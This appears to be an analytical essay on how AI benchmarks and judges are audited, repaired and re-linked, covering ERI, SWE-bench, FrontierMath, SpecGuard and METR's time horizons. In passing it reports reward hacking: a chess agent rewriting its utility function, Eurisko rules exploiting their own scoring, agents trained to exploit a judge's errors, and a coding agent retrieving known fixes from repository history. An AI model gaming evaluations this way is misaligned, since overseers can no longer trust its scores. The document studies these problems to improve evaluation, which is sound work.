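*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to write 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, checked a random tenth of the questions that passed automatic filtering. Seven models answered a sample of more than 5,000 questions. Three judges from different companies compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5. GPT-5, also from OpenAI, had the highest average score at 4.48, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 4.30.

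Naser and colleagues argue that errors in the reference answers "affect all models equally" and therefore can't distort the ranking. To test this, let e be the share of questions with a wrong reference answer. Let a be the share of the other questions that a model gets right, and let s be how often it gives the same wrong answer as the reference when the reference is wrong. If each answer simply counts as right or wrong, the model's score is

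(1 − e)a + es,

and the gap between models A and B is

(1 − e)(a_A − a_B) + e(s_A − s_B).

Errors in the reference answers affect both models equally only if s_A = s_B. Suppose the two models are equally good and 5% of the reference answers are wrong. If A repeats 60% of those errors (s_A = 0.6) and B repeats 20% (s_B = 0.2), A scores two percentage points higher. A model related to the one that wrote the answers would plausibly repeat more of the errors, as A does here.

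Naser and colleagues also say that the generator, the evaluated models and the judges "share no training pipeline". But the model that wrote the answers, the model that checked them, the top-scoring model and one of the judges all come from OpenAI. Naser and colleagues give no figure for how often GPT-5 repeats GPT-5 Mini's mistakes.

Naser and colleagues put the error rate in the reference answers at no more than 1.7%, which would be too low to produce GPT-5's lead of 0.17 over Claude Sonnet 4. Even in the most extreme case, where GPT-5 repeats every error and gets 5 each time while Claude repeats none and gets 1, about 4% of the reference answers would have to be wrong. If GPT-5 repeats errors 40 percentage points more often than Claude and a mismatch lowers the score by three points, about 14% would have to be wrong.

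That estimate has the same weakness, though. Naser and colleagues counted the questions on which the leading models scored 3 or less, reasoning that a strong model would contradict a wrong reference answer and lose points. But if the leading models make the same mistake as GPT-5 Mini, they agree with the wrong answer and score well, so the question isn't counted. The 1.7% is therefore not an upper limit. They also found that all three leading models scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions, but this check can't detect shared errors either.

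The judges are less of a worry. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest and Mistral Small 3 the most lenient, but each judge was consistently strict or lenient across the seven models, so the ranking didn't depend on the judge. However, all three saw the same reference answers, so their agreement isn't evidence that those answers are right.

GPT-5's lead may well be real. To find out, engineers could answer 300 random questions without seeing the reference answers. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, the engineers would find about 15 errors and could count how often each model repeats them. Fifteen errors would be enough to reveal a large difference between the models, but not a small one. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check a sample, but the check would support their claim only if it included this comparison between models.

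### What can serve as a fixed reference

Executable outcomes are the natural choice to hold fixed when software can check whether the system succeeded. In MOSAIC-Bench, a program attempts each exploit on a running copy of the application, and no language model helps determine the result. Such programs take skill to write but are easy to rerun. Steinberg and Gal rechecked 100 reported exploits by hand and found that all were real, which puts the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate at 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. The sample covered only the five most common of the benchmark's 31 kinds of flaw.

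Steinberg and Gal didn't measure the opposite error, in which the program misses a real flaw. They argue that this error must be limited, because each program finds the flaw in a reference version of the code. But an agent may write code with a flaw that the program never tests for. Any executable check detects only what its writer thought of, so it usually doesn't measure whether the code is readable or easy to maintain.

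Human labels can cover those qualities. For labels to serve as a fixed reference, the labellers should not know which system produced an output, what the judge decided, or how their answer would affect the score. Two engineers who each label the same 200 patches at 20 minutes a patch need about 133 hours between them, but how often they disagree can be used to estimate their error rate. If each engineer gets 10% of the pass-or-fail labels wrong, independently of the other, they will disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of the patches and both be wrong on only 1%. The calculation fails if they share a misconception, so they should come from different teams.

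Planted faults, which work like the test pulses in the gravitational-wave detectors, take little effort to produce, but evaluators need more of them than one might expect. A judge that catches all 20 planted faults could still miss up to 14% of such faults, at the same 95% level. Evaluators should also avoid using models from the judge's own family to write the faults, since a model may more easily recognise faults it would think of itself. Weber's objection, that real cases may differ from planted ones, applies however many faults they plant.

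Later real-world results are the hardest for a developer to influence. For a coding agent, these might be whether the maintainers had to undo a patch within six months, or whether users reported the bug again. These results take a long time to arrive, and they are noisy because maintainers also undo good patches when their plans change. They also cover only the patches that the judge accepted, since a rejected patch never goes into use and nobody learns whether it would have worked. If the judge wrongly accepts 5 patches and wrongly rejects 15, real-world results can reveal only the 5. The company could release a few rejected patches in a test environment to look for wrong rejections.

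The best reference depends on which part is being revised. The reference and the part it checks should be likely to go wrong in different cases, as with the two methods behind the new kilogram. Engineers' tests are therefore a good reference when the judge is being revised, and blind labels are better when the tests are. Whichever reference a company chooses, it should go through its dependency list again. For example, real-world results are no longer independent if the agent also writes the bug reports and decides which patches to undo.

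### Whose criterion judges a change of criterion

Sometimes a revision replaces the criterion itself, for example when one judge replaces another. Deciding whether the new judge is better also requires a criterion. Koch calls this difficulty the evaluative lock. If we use the old criterion to approve the change, it remains the final standard. If we use a different one, we have to state what it is and how it relates to the old one.

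Either way, some criterion stays fixed during the decision. Koch calls this local evaluative closure and stresses that it is temporary, since the criterion may itself be revised later. His paper is a conceptual classification without experiments, but the point is hard to avoid because any definite verdict on a change requires some standard.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows formally what goes wrong if the new criterion judges itself. Its model is an idealised agent with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. At every step the agent chooses both an action and the utility function it will use from the next step on. In the paper's example, an agent earns rewards for playing chess through a text interface, and a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function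 with one that always returns 1.

An example with invented numbers shows when the agent would rewrite its utility function. Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the step before, so a constant reward of r per step is worth r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r. The agent expects to earn 0.6 per step by playing chess, which is worth 6. If it values the future by the utility function it will have then, rewriting is worth 10, so it rewrites. If it uses its current function, it expects that the rewritten agent would stop trying to win and might earn only 0.1 per step, worth 1, so it leaves the function alone.

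An agent that uses its current utility function must also foresee that it will behave differently after the rewrite. Otherwise it expects 6 whether it rewrites or not, and has no reason to avoid the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent both anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates them by its current utility function. Such an agent can still accept improvements, such as a change that makes it compute faster while behaving in essentially the same way.

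The result concerns idealised agents and applies to revising evaluations only by analogy, but the analogy is close. Suppose the company's old judge accepts 60 of 100 patches and a proposed new one accepts 90. The new judge's own verdicts imply that the agent has improved greatly and that the old judge was far too strict. The company then compares both judges with blind human labels on 200 patches. The old judge agrees with 170 of the labels and the new one with 150, so the company should keep the old one.

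The condition about foresight also applies here. Even if the new judge had agreed with 180 labels, that agreement would cover only patches that agents wrote before the judge came into use. Agents later trained to satisfy the new judge may learn its errors, so the company should also test the judge on patches from an agent already trained this way.

The theorem doesn't show that the current criterion is good. An agent that meets both conditions will preserve a foolish utility function as reliably as a sensible one. Likewise, if the company uses the old judge to decide whether to replace that judge, it will preserve the judge's faults. This is why the labels in the example come from neither judge.

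### The verifier gap

Even a reference that neither judge produced can be too narrow. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) describe a "verifier gap" in AI systems meant to make discoveries. Sometimes the standard of success is clear but slow to apply, as when a drug candidate needs years of clinical validation. In other cases, the current evaluator can't measure a new idea's value at all because the tasks that would show its usefulness don't exist yet. Their examples include the concepts of entropy and the gene, which proved valuable through the theories and experiments they later made possible.

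A valid objection to fixed references is that they can count an agent's best work as a failure. Suppose a coding agent replaces a fragile module with a simpler design that prevents a whole class of bugs. The hidden tests call a function by a name that the new design doesn't use, so every test will fail unless the tests are changed.

The company can revise the tests too, but it should not do so in the same step as it revises whatever they check. It might hold the tests fixed while it revises the judge, and later hold a set of blind human labels fixed while it revises the tests. Suppose the tests and the judge disagree on 12 of 100 patches. A reviser who may change both can make them agree by choosing either verdict for each of the 12, which gives 2^12, or 4,096, ways to reach perfect agreement, including one that passes all 12 patches. If the tests are fixed, only one set of verdicts produces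 agreement, and the judge can fail to match it.

Cao and Yang recommend something similar when verification is slow. A system may use a faster substitute for the real outcome to guide its search, but it must correct the substitute whenever real outcomes arrive, and override it where the two disagree. They cite Eurisko, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, including those for judging which ideas were worth pursuing. Some of its rules gained credit by exploiting the criterion used to score them. A few recent systems, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine, also change both the evaluator and the system it evaluates, which makes a separate reference more important.

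Even if evaluators revise references in turn, a valuable new design can still fail until someone finds evidence of its value that an existing reference can detect. Cao and Yang suggest keeping apparently useless ideas long enough for later uses to show their worth. Evaluators can do the same by storing disputed failures and rescoring them each time they revise the tests.

But a developer could excuse any failure by saying that the test is too narrow to measure the agent's achievement. That excuse is circular unless the developer names a later result that would refute it. For the redesigned module, the developer could predict that bug reports will fall by half over the next six months. If they don't, the original failure stands.

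## Correcting faulty items in a benchmark

A developer who blames a benchmark item for a system's failure is sometimes right. A faulty item can reject correct answers, which lowers scores. For example, its answer key may be wrong, or a test may require a function name that isn't in the instructions. A faulty item can also accept wrong answers, which raises scores. For example, its tests may never use the feature that the agent had to build. Evaluators mostly investigate failures, so they find many items that reject correct answers and few that accept wrong ones.

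### Auditing only the failures

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 80 reject every answer and 40 accept every answer. A system solves 70% of the other 880, or 616 items. It also passes the 40 that accept every answer, so it scores 656 out of 1,000.

Auditors then read all 344 failures and delete the 80 broken items among them. Nobody reads the passes, so the 40 lenient items among them remain.

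| What the auditors read | Items left | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 656 | 65.6% |
| Failures only | 920 | 656 | 71.3% |
| All items | 880 | 616 | 70.0% |

The audit of failures brings this score closer to the true value, from 4.4 points too low to 1.3 points too high, only because strict items outnumber lenient ones here. If 40 items rejected everything and 80 accepted everything, the original score would be 69.6%, which is almost right, and the same audit would raise it to 72.5%.

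In general, if a system solves a share p of S sound items, and A items accept every answer, a perfect audit of its failures leaves a score of

(pS + A)/(S + A),

which is too high by A(1 − p)/(S + A). The remaining error always favours the system, and it favours weak systems most. In the original example, a system that truly solves 30% of the sound items would end with 33.0%, which is 3 points too high.

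### When auditors read only one system's failures

If the broken items reject every answer, auditors can find them all by checking one system's failures, but they must still rescore every system. If they rescore only system A, its score rises to 71.3% while an equally good system B stays at 65.6%.

But strict tests often reject some correct answers and accept others. For example, a test that requires a particular function name passes correct code only if the agent happened to choose that name. Suppose agents A and B each solve 70% of the 880 sound items and write correct code for all 80 items with strict tests. Half of the strict tests accept only A's way of writing the code, and the other half accept only B's. Each agent also passes the 40 lenient items, so each has 616 + 40 + 40 = 696 passes out of 1,000 and scores 69.6%.

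The auditors now read A's failures, delete the 40 strict items that A failed, and rescore both agents on the remaining 960. A keeps its 696 passes and scores 72.5%. B loses its 40 passes on the deleted items and scores 656/960, or 68.3%. Every deletion was justified and the auditors applied it to both agents, yet two equally good agents end up 4.2 points apart. If the auditors had read both agents' failures, they would have deleted all 80 strict items and both agents would have scored 71.3%. A company that audits a public benchmark by reading its own model's failures can introduce this bias without intending to.

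### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 coding tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. Each task pairs a reported issue with the tests that came with the programmers' fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, then selected the 500 from those.

Many faults survived that review, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company's audit, published in February 2026, covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforce implementation details that the task leaves open. In 26, the tests check functionality that the description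 does not ask for, and the other seven have miscellaneous faults.

In one task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test has run. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three issues that the original programmers fixed at once, but the description includes only one of them.

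OpenAI found faults in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks it audited. It chose those tasks for being hard to pass, and tasks that reject correct answers are hard to pass, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full set, which is a minimum because nobody reviewed the other 362. o3 consistently passed those 362, so few of them can reject every correct answer. But they could accept wrong answers, or reject correct ones that differ from what o3 usually writes, and an audit that starts from o3's failures would miss both faults.

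If the 82 tasks were impossible, no system could score above 83.6%. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from roughly the right version of the software. Tests this strict can therefore reward a model for having seen the original fix in training.

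Deleting faulty items can change a ranking. Suppose two models each pass 400 of the 500 tasks, but the first model's passes include 31 of the 82 faulty tasks and the second's include none. On the remaining 418 tasks, the first model passes 369 (88.3%) and the second passes 400 (95.7%).

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro instead, but by July 2026 it had audited that benchmark too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and inspecting the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the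 benchmark. In a second review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

Unlike the audit of SWE-bench Verified, this one also looked for tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI takes the difference as a sign that the agent-assisted review was conservative.

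Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the estimate counts all of them as sound. Dan and colleagues, who reviewed every task, repaired or removed 480. Part of that difference probably comes from their lower threshold, because a reviewer can improve an unclear instruction without deciding that the task is broken.

A random sample turned up a different mix of faults. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes its author's audit, done with Claude, of 100 randomly chosen tasks. It names lenient tests as the most common problem, but later gives the same rank to instructions that demand details no test checks. One task asks the agent to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another task's tests reject correct code because they were written before the programmers fixed a bug in an "is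 not one of" operator, and they require the buggy behaviour. One person's judgements with one model's help are weak evidence about how many tasks are faulty, but the tasks were not chosen because a system had failed them.

Reading successful runs can also reveal how an agent passed. Hyrax (2026) reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding editor and its own models. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes, the agent had retrieved the fix from the repository's history or the web. When Cursor closed both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The passes with retrieved fixes had made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the agent could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix. Evaluators should therefore correct for a shortcut by closing it and running the systems again, because subtracting every suspicious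 pass can remove too much.

### FrontierMath and disagreement with the answer key

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists mostly of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. The hardest problems, Tier 4, are at research level. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a single number. A model rarely gets credit for a wrong answer, because it would have to make exactly the same mistake as the problem's author. Most errors in these problems should therefore lower scores.

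A notice dated 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but postponed rescoring until people had reviewed them. It released the corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that this version corrects 135 problems and removes 12, together 42% of the original 350.

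Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models scored higher "across the board" on the corrected FrontierMath and that their rankings stayed similar. We have to rely on a consultancy's blog for the size of the change. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections.

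That explanation only just fits the numbers. The old Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so a score of 35.4% means GPT-5.5 solved 17. The new one has 41, of which at most 12 were corrected. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before correction and solved them afterwards, and had solved none of the deleted problems, it would have reached 29 out of 41, or 71%. A perfect result on the corrected problems is possible but unlikely, so some of the rise probably comes from differences between the runs. Digital Applied warns that the two figures come from different reporting moments.

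An error can also come to light when several models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a public problem whose statement contained an error. Several models had given the same twelve-digit number, which was the right answer to the problem as written. Epoch AI doesn't say whether this agreement led it to the error, but unrelated models are very unlikely to produce the same twelve-digit number by chance.

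This method works better when the models are better. Suppose three models each independently solve a share q of the problems, and auditors flag a problem when at least two models give the same answer and the key differs. The auditors will then notice a wrong key whenever at least two models find the correct answer, which has probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³. This is 78% for q = 0.7 but only 10% for q = 0.2. When no model could solve most of FrontierMath, disagreement with the key would have exposed few of its errors. Digital Applied reports that early human reviews had flagged only about one problem in 20. The method still misses errors that the models share with the key. Naser and colleagues' estimate for their engineering questions had the same weakness.

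A mathematics problem can be faulty even when its answer key is correct. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The model's answer was correct, so only someone reviewing correct answers would have noticed the shortcut.

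### Proving that a task is broken

Auditors can look for some faults before any system attempts a task. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a program that tries to prove that no solution could satisfy both a task's description and its tests. The program uses Lean, a programming language with a small checker for mathematical proofs.

First, a language model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a runnable specification of the intended behaviour. Another instance of the model translates the tests into Lean. A third writes a connector that feeds each test's inputs to the specification and compares the result with what the test demands. If the specification and the translated tests conflict, the proof shows that

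¬∃f: Spec(f) ∧ Test(f),

meaning that no implementation f satisfies both. In one example, a Django function should print years with four digits, so year 1 becomes 0001. Someone has altered the test to expect 001. The specification returns 0001, the comparison fails, and Lean confirms the conflict by simple computation.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict the task descriptions, then tried SpecGuard on them with four models. Depending on the model, it detected 57.0% to 72.8% of the conflicts and produced proofs for 47.0% to 51.1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected 57.0% of the conflicts and wrongly cleared 8.1% of the altered tasks. A judge that simply gave the same model's opinion detected slightly more conflicts, 60.2%, but wrongly cleared 39.8% of the tasks. SpecGuard cleared fewer because it returned "inconclusive" on 34.9% of them, whereas the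 judge never did.

Lean checks the proof but can't check whether the specification and the translated tests mean what the originals meant. An annotator who examined 60 proofs found 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. One proof never used the test's demand at all, so it would have gone through whatever the test required. (A formal specification can be faulty in other ways too.)

The method also flags between 3.4% and 12.0% of sound tasks, depending on the model. Suppose the 80 strict items in the earlier 1,000-item benchmark are conflicts that GPT-5.6 Sol finds at the rate above. It would flag about 46 of them, along with 6% of the other 920 items, or about 55. More than half of the flags would then be wrong, so a flag alone isn't enough reason to delete an item. However, some of these false alarms may be real faults, because the false-alarm rate comes from unaltered SWE-bench tasks, which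 Biyani and Dvijotham count as sound.

The program is more useful for deciding what people should read. If reviewers read the inconclusive cases as well as the detected ones, they would see about 92% of the conflicts and 24% of the unaltered tasks. Here, that is about 295 items, containing 74 of the 80 faults. These rates come mostly from artificial faults. Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, the program detected nine, cleared one and was inconclusive on 12.

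Even a perfect check for conflicts between tests and task descriptions would find only some of the items that reject correct answers. The pylint test that imports get_annotation doesn't conflict with its description, since a solution can satisfy both by using that name. The SymPy task isn't a conflict either, because an agent could fix all three issues. Most of the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified were of these two kinds. The check would also miss lenient tests, because every correct solution passes them. Auditors can find lenient tests by checking whether deliberately incomplete solutions pass.

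A proof that the description and the tests conflict also doesn't show which is wrong. Biyani and Dvijotham trust the description and suspect the tests, while Dan and colleagues did the reverse and held the tests fixed. Either choice can be reasonable, but auditors should make it before they see which systems it helps.

### How to audit both kinds of fault

Auditors should write their repair rules before they look at any results. The rules should cover what counts as a fault, whether to change the instruction or the test, and what to do when reviewers can't agree. For example, a test might count as too strict if it requires a name that appears in neither the instruction nor the existing code.

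They should then draw a random sample that includes both passes and failures. In the 1,000-item example, they might take 100 of the 656 passes and 100 of the 344 failures, and would expect about 6 faulty passes and 23 faulty failures. Scaled up, that is about 39 lenient items among the passes and 79 strict ones among the failures, which gives a corrected score of (656 − 39)/(1,000 − 39 − 79), or 70.0%. Two hundred reviews are enough for a rough correction, but the estimate is uncertain. Finding 6 faulty passes in 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%, and that range alone puts the corrected score anywhere from 68% to 71%.

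Such a sample can be used to estimate how much faulty items distort one system's score, but not to correct the benchmark. If the estimated distortion is large enough to justify corrections, the auditors should review every item, or at least choose which items to review without regard to how any particular system did on them.

Reviewers should not know which system produced an answer or whether it passed. Suppose they wrongly call 10% of sound items faulty. If they review only failures, they will delete about 26 of the 264 genuine failures along with the 80 broken items, and the score will rise to 656/894, or 73.4%. If they review all items blind, they will wrongly delete passes and failures at the same rate, and the expected score will stay at 70%.

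In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI asked the engineers to form their own view of each task before they used the automated analysis. That was a sensible precaution, but they saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. None of the 286 tasks had "not broken" as its most common label. Either the filter was very good or the engineers expected to find faults. Including some unflagged tasks would have helped to show which.

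After the repairs, the auditors should rescore every system. They can regrade stored answers if only the grading was wrong, but they have to run the systems again if the question itself changes. According to its changelog, Epoch AI did both when it corrected two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. It regraded the old answers to one problem, but for the other it reran only the models that had scored above 10%. This saved money, and weak models would rarely have solved the corrected problem. Still, the models that weren't rerun had no chance to gain the two points or so that one problem out of 48 is worth.

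The auditors should also publish both versions of the benchmark, with a list of every change and each system's score on each version. Epoch AI, for instance, keeps the old FrontierMath page online. Readers can see what effect the repairs had, and evaluators can work out how to link the old scores to the new ones.

### When to repair, delete or retire

Repairing an item makes sense when reviewers agree on what it was meant to ask and someone who hasn't seen the reference solution can solve the repaired version. Deleting it is better when experts can't settle on the right answer, or when a repair would create a new task.

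Deletion can make a benchmark easier or harder even if every deleted item was faulty. Suppose a benchmark has 600 short tasks and 400 long ones, and a system would solve 90% of the short tasks and 50% of the long ones if all of them were sound. Its true score is 74%. Long tasks have more details to get wrong, so 30% of them are faulty, compared with 5% of the short ones. Deleting the faulty tasks leaves 570 short and 280 long ones. The system solves 513 + 140 = 653 of these 850, or 76.8%. This is almost three points above its true score because the remaining tasks are easier on average. Auditors can correct this by giving short and long tasks their original weights of 60% and 40%, or by replacing the deleted tasks with new ones of the same kind.

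Epoch AI removed 7 of the 50 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 but only 5 of the other 300. Epoch AI reports Tier 4 separately, so the Tier 4 deletions don't change the mix of problems in the lower tiers, but the problems left in Tier 4 may still be easier than the original set.

Deleting only the tasks where automatic detection proves a conflict would also remove faulty tasks unevenly, leaving most of the faulty algorithmic ones in place. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Biyani and Dvijotham obtained proofs in 63.4% of runs on tasks whose behaviour depends only on explicit inputs, but in 17.8% of runs on tasks that need a heavy algorithm.

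Retiring a benchmark makes sense when repairs can't restore the information it used to give. OpenAI gave two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified: faulty tests, and evidence that all the frontier models it tested had seen some of the problems or fixes in training. Repairing the tests would not have solved the second problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. That fault was in the harness and was easier to repair, as Cursor's rerun shows.

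Retiring a benchmark can spare a developer an unfavourable comparison, although it doesn't raise anyone's score. OpenAI could be suspected of this motive because it competes on both of the benchmarks it stopped recommending, and it audited SWE-bench Verified after progress on it had slowed. However, its evidence of faults is detailed, and Dan and colleagues also found many faults in SWE-bench Pro. A developer could avoid such suspicion by stating in advance when it will stop using a benchmark, for example once a blind random sample shows that more than 15% of the items are faulty.

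## Comparing scores from the old and new versions

Correcting a benchmark breaks the series of scores that people used to follow progress. GPT-5.5's reported score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath roughly doubled with the corrected version, although the model was the same. When a newer system is tested only on the new version and scores higher than its predecessors did on the old one, the system may have improved, the new items may be easier, the harness may suit the system better, or the evaluators may have changed the statistical model that turns raw results into a score.

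Suppose system X scored 60% on the old version and system Y later scores 75% on the new one. If evaluators run X on the new version and it scores 70%, 10 of the 15 points come from the change in the test and 5 from the difference between the systems. X is called a common system because it has been run on both versions. If evaluators can no longer run X, they can compare X and Y on common items, which are the questions that appear in both versions. If X solved 60% of those and Y solves 65%, Y is 5 points better on them.

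Both comparisons assume that the harness stayed the same. Evaluators measure the effect of changing the harness by running one system on the same items in the old and new harnesses. They measure the effect of changing the statistical model by applying the old and new models to the same stored results, which requires no new runs.

### Item response theory and linking

A percentage mixes the ability of the system with the difficulty of the items. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates the two. In a common form of it, the probability that a system of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b is

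P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a, the item's discrimination, determines how steeply the probability rises with ability. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty solves it half the time. If a = 1 and the system is one unit above the item, it solves it 73% of the time.

These probabilities stay the same if we add 5 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every a. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary. Two versions of a test usually end up with different zeros and units, and linking puts both versions on one scale.

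Mean-sigma linking uses the common items to find a line, new = A × old + B. A is the standard deviation of their new difficulties divided by that of their old ones, and B is the new mean minus A times the old mean. Suppose three common items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −0.5, 0.7 and 1.9 on the new one. The standard deviation has grown by a factor of 1.2 and the mean has moved from 0 to 0.7, so A = 1.2 and B = 0.7. A system with an ability of 2 on the old scale has an ability of 1.2 × 2 + 0.7 = 3.1 on the new one. It is therefore stronger than a system that scores 2.5 on the new scale, although its original score of 2 was lower.

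Now suppose the hardest common item has leaked into the newer systems' training data. They solve it so often that its new difficulty is estimated at 0.7 instead of 1.9. The new difficulties have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for the old ones, so A falls to 0.69 and B to 0.3. The old ability of 2 becomes about 1.69. The new system, at 2.5, appears to be 0.8 ahead when it is really 0.6 behind. This happens even if the new system's score comes entirely from items that did not leak, because the leak lowers the old system's converted score.

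With only three common items, converting each one's old difficulty and comparing the result with its new difficulty identifies the wrong item as leaked. The distorted line predicts new difficulties of −0.39, 0.30 and 0.99. The middle item is off by 0.40 and the leaked one by only 0.29, because the leaked item has pulled the line towards itself.

The check works when the two versions have more items in common. Suppose they share nine, with old difficulties from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and only the item at 1 leaks. The link is then A = 1.15 and B = 0.57. The leaked item is 1.02 below its predicted difficulty, and no other item is off by more than 0.23. Dropping the leaked item and recalculating restores A = 1.2 and B = 0.7. Even if nobody noticed the leak, the old ability of 2 would convert to 2.88, and the new system would correctly rank lower.

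A large deviation shows that an item has become easier relative to the others, but not why. Evaluators can change the item's names and numbers and see whether the newer systems still solve it. If so, the systems may really have improved most at the skill it tests, and dropping the item would hide that progress. If many items move in different directions, their relative difficulty differs between the two versions, and no straight line will link the versions properly.

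Systems tested on both versions can provide the link instead. If two old systems have abilities of 0 and 2 on the old version and 0.7 and 3.1 on the new one, the line is again 1.2 × old + 0.7. A frozen model can't learn leaked items later. But if it had already memorised some old items, its score will drop on the new version for that reason alone. The link will then give converted scores that are too low to other old systems that hadn't memorised anything.

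### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a similar formula but takes its difficulties from people. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which its model predicts that a system will succeed half the time:

P = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. So log h is the ability and log t is the difficulty. Human time doesn't fully determine how hard a task is for an AI system, so the horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite. Different suites can therefore give the same system different horizons, which is why they need to be linked.

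In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, which increased the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to game. Only 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, are unchanged. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest.

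METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a substantially different harness, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. These are the values it lists in both versions, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
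| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The old models' estimated horizons fell and the recent ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old suite and 61 times on the new one, although neither model had changed. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024. METR describes the first change as 20% more rapid progress, but a doubling time about 20% shorter means 26% more doublings per year.

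The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had no new values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old values with new ones for later models. If those three had fallen as GPT-4 did, the long trend would probably have become steeper too. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says this is a natural consequence of adding tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them.

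METR also moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. It ran three models in all four combinations of suite and harness, which gives these horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
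| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new suite adds 22 minutes to the horizon on Vivaria but 41 on Inspect, so the effect of the tasks depends on the harness. For GPT-4o, changing either the suite or the harness alone lowers the horizon by about a third, but changing both lowers it by less than half. These numbers are noisy. In a more sensitive task-by-task comparison of success rates, METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria with the old tasks. METR attributes most of the change in horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

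### The correction of March 2026

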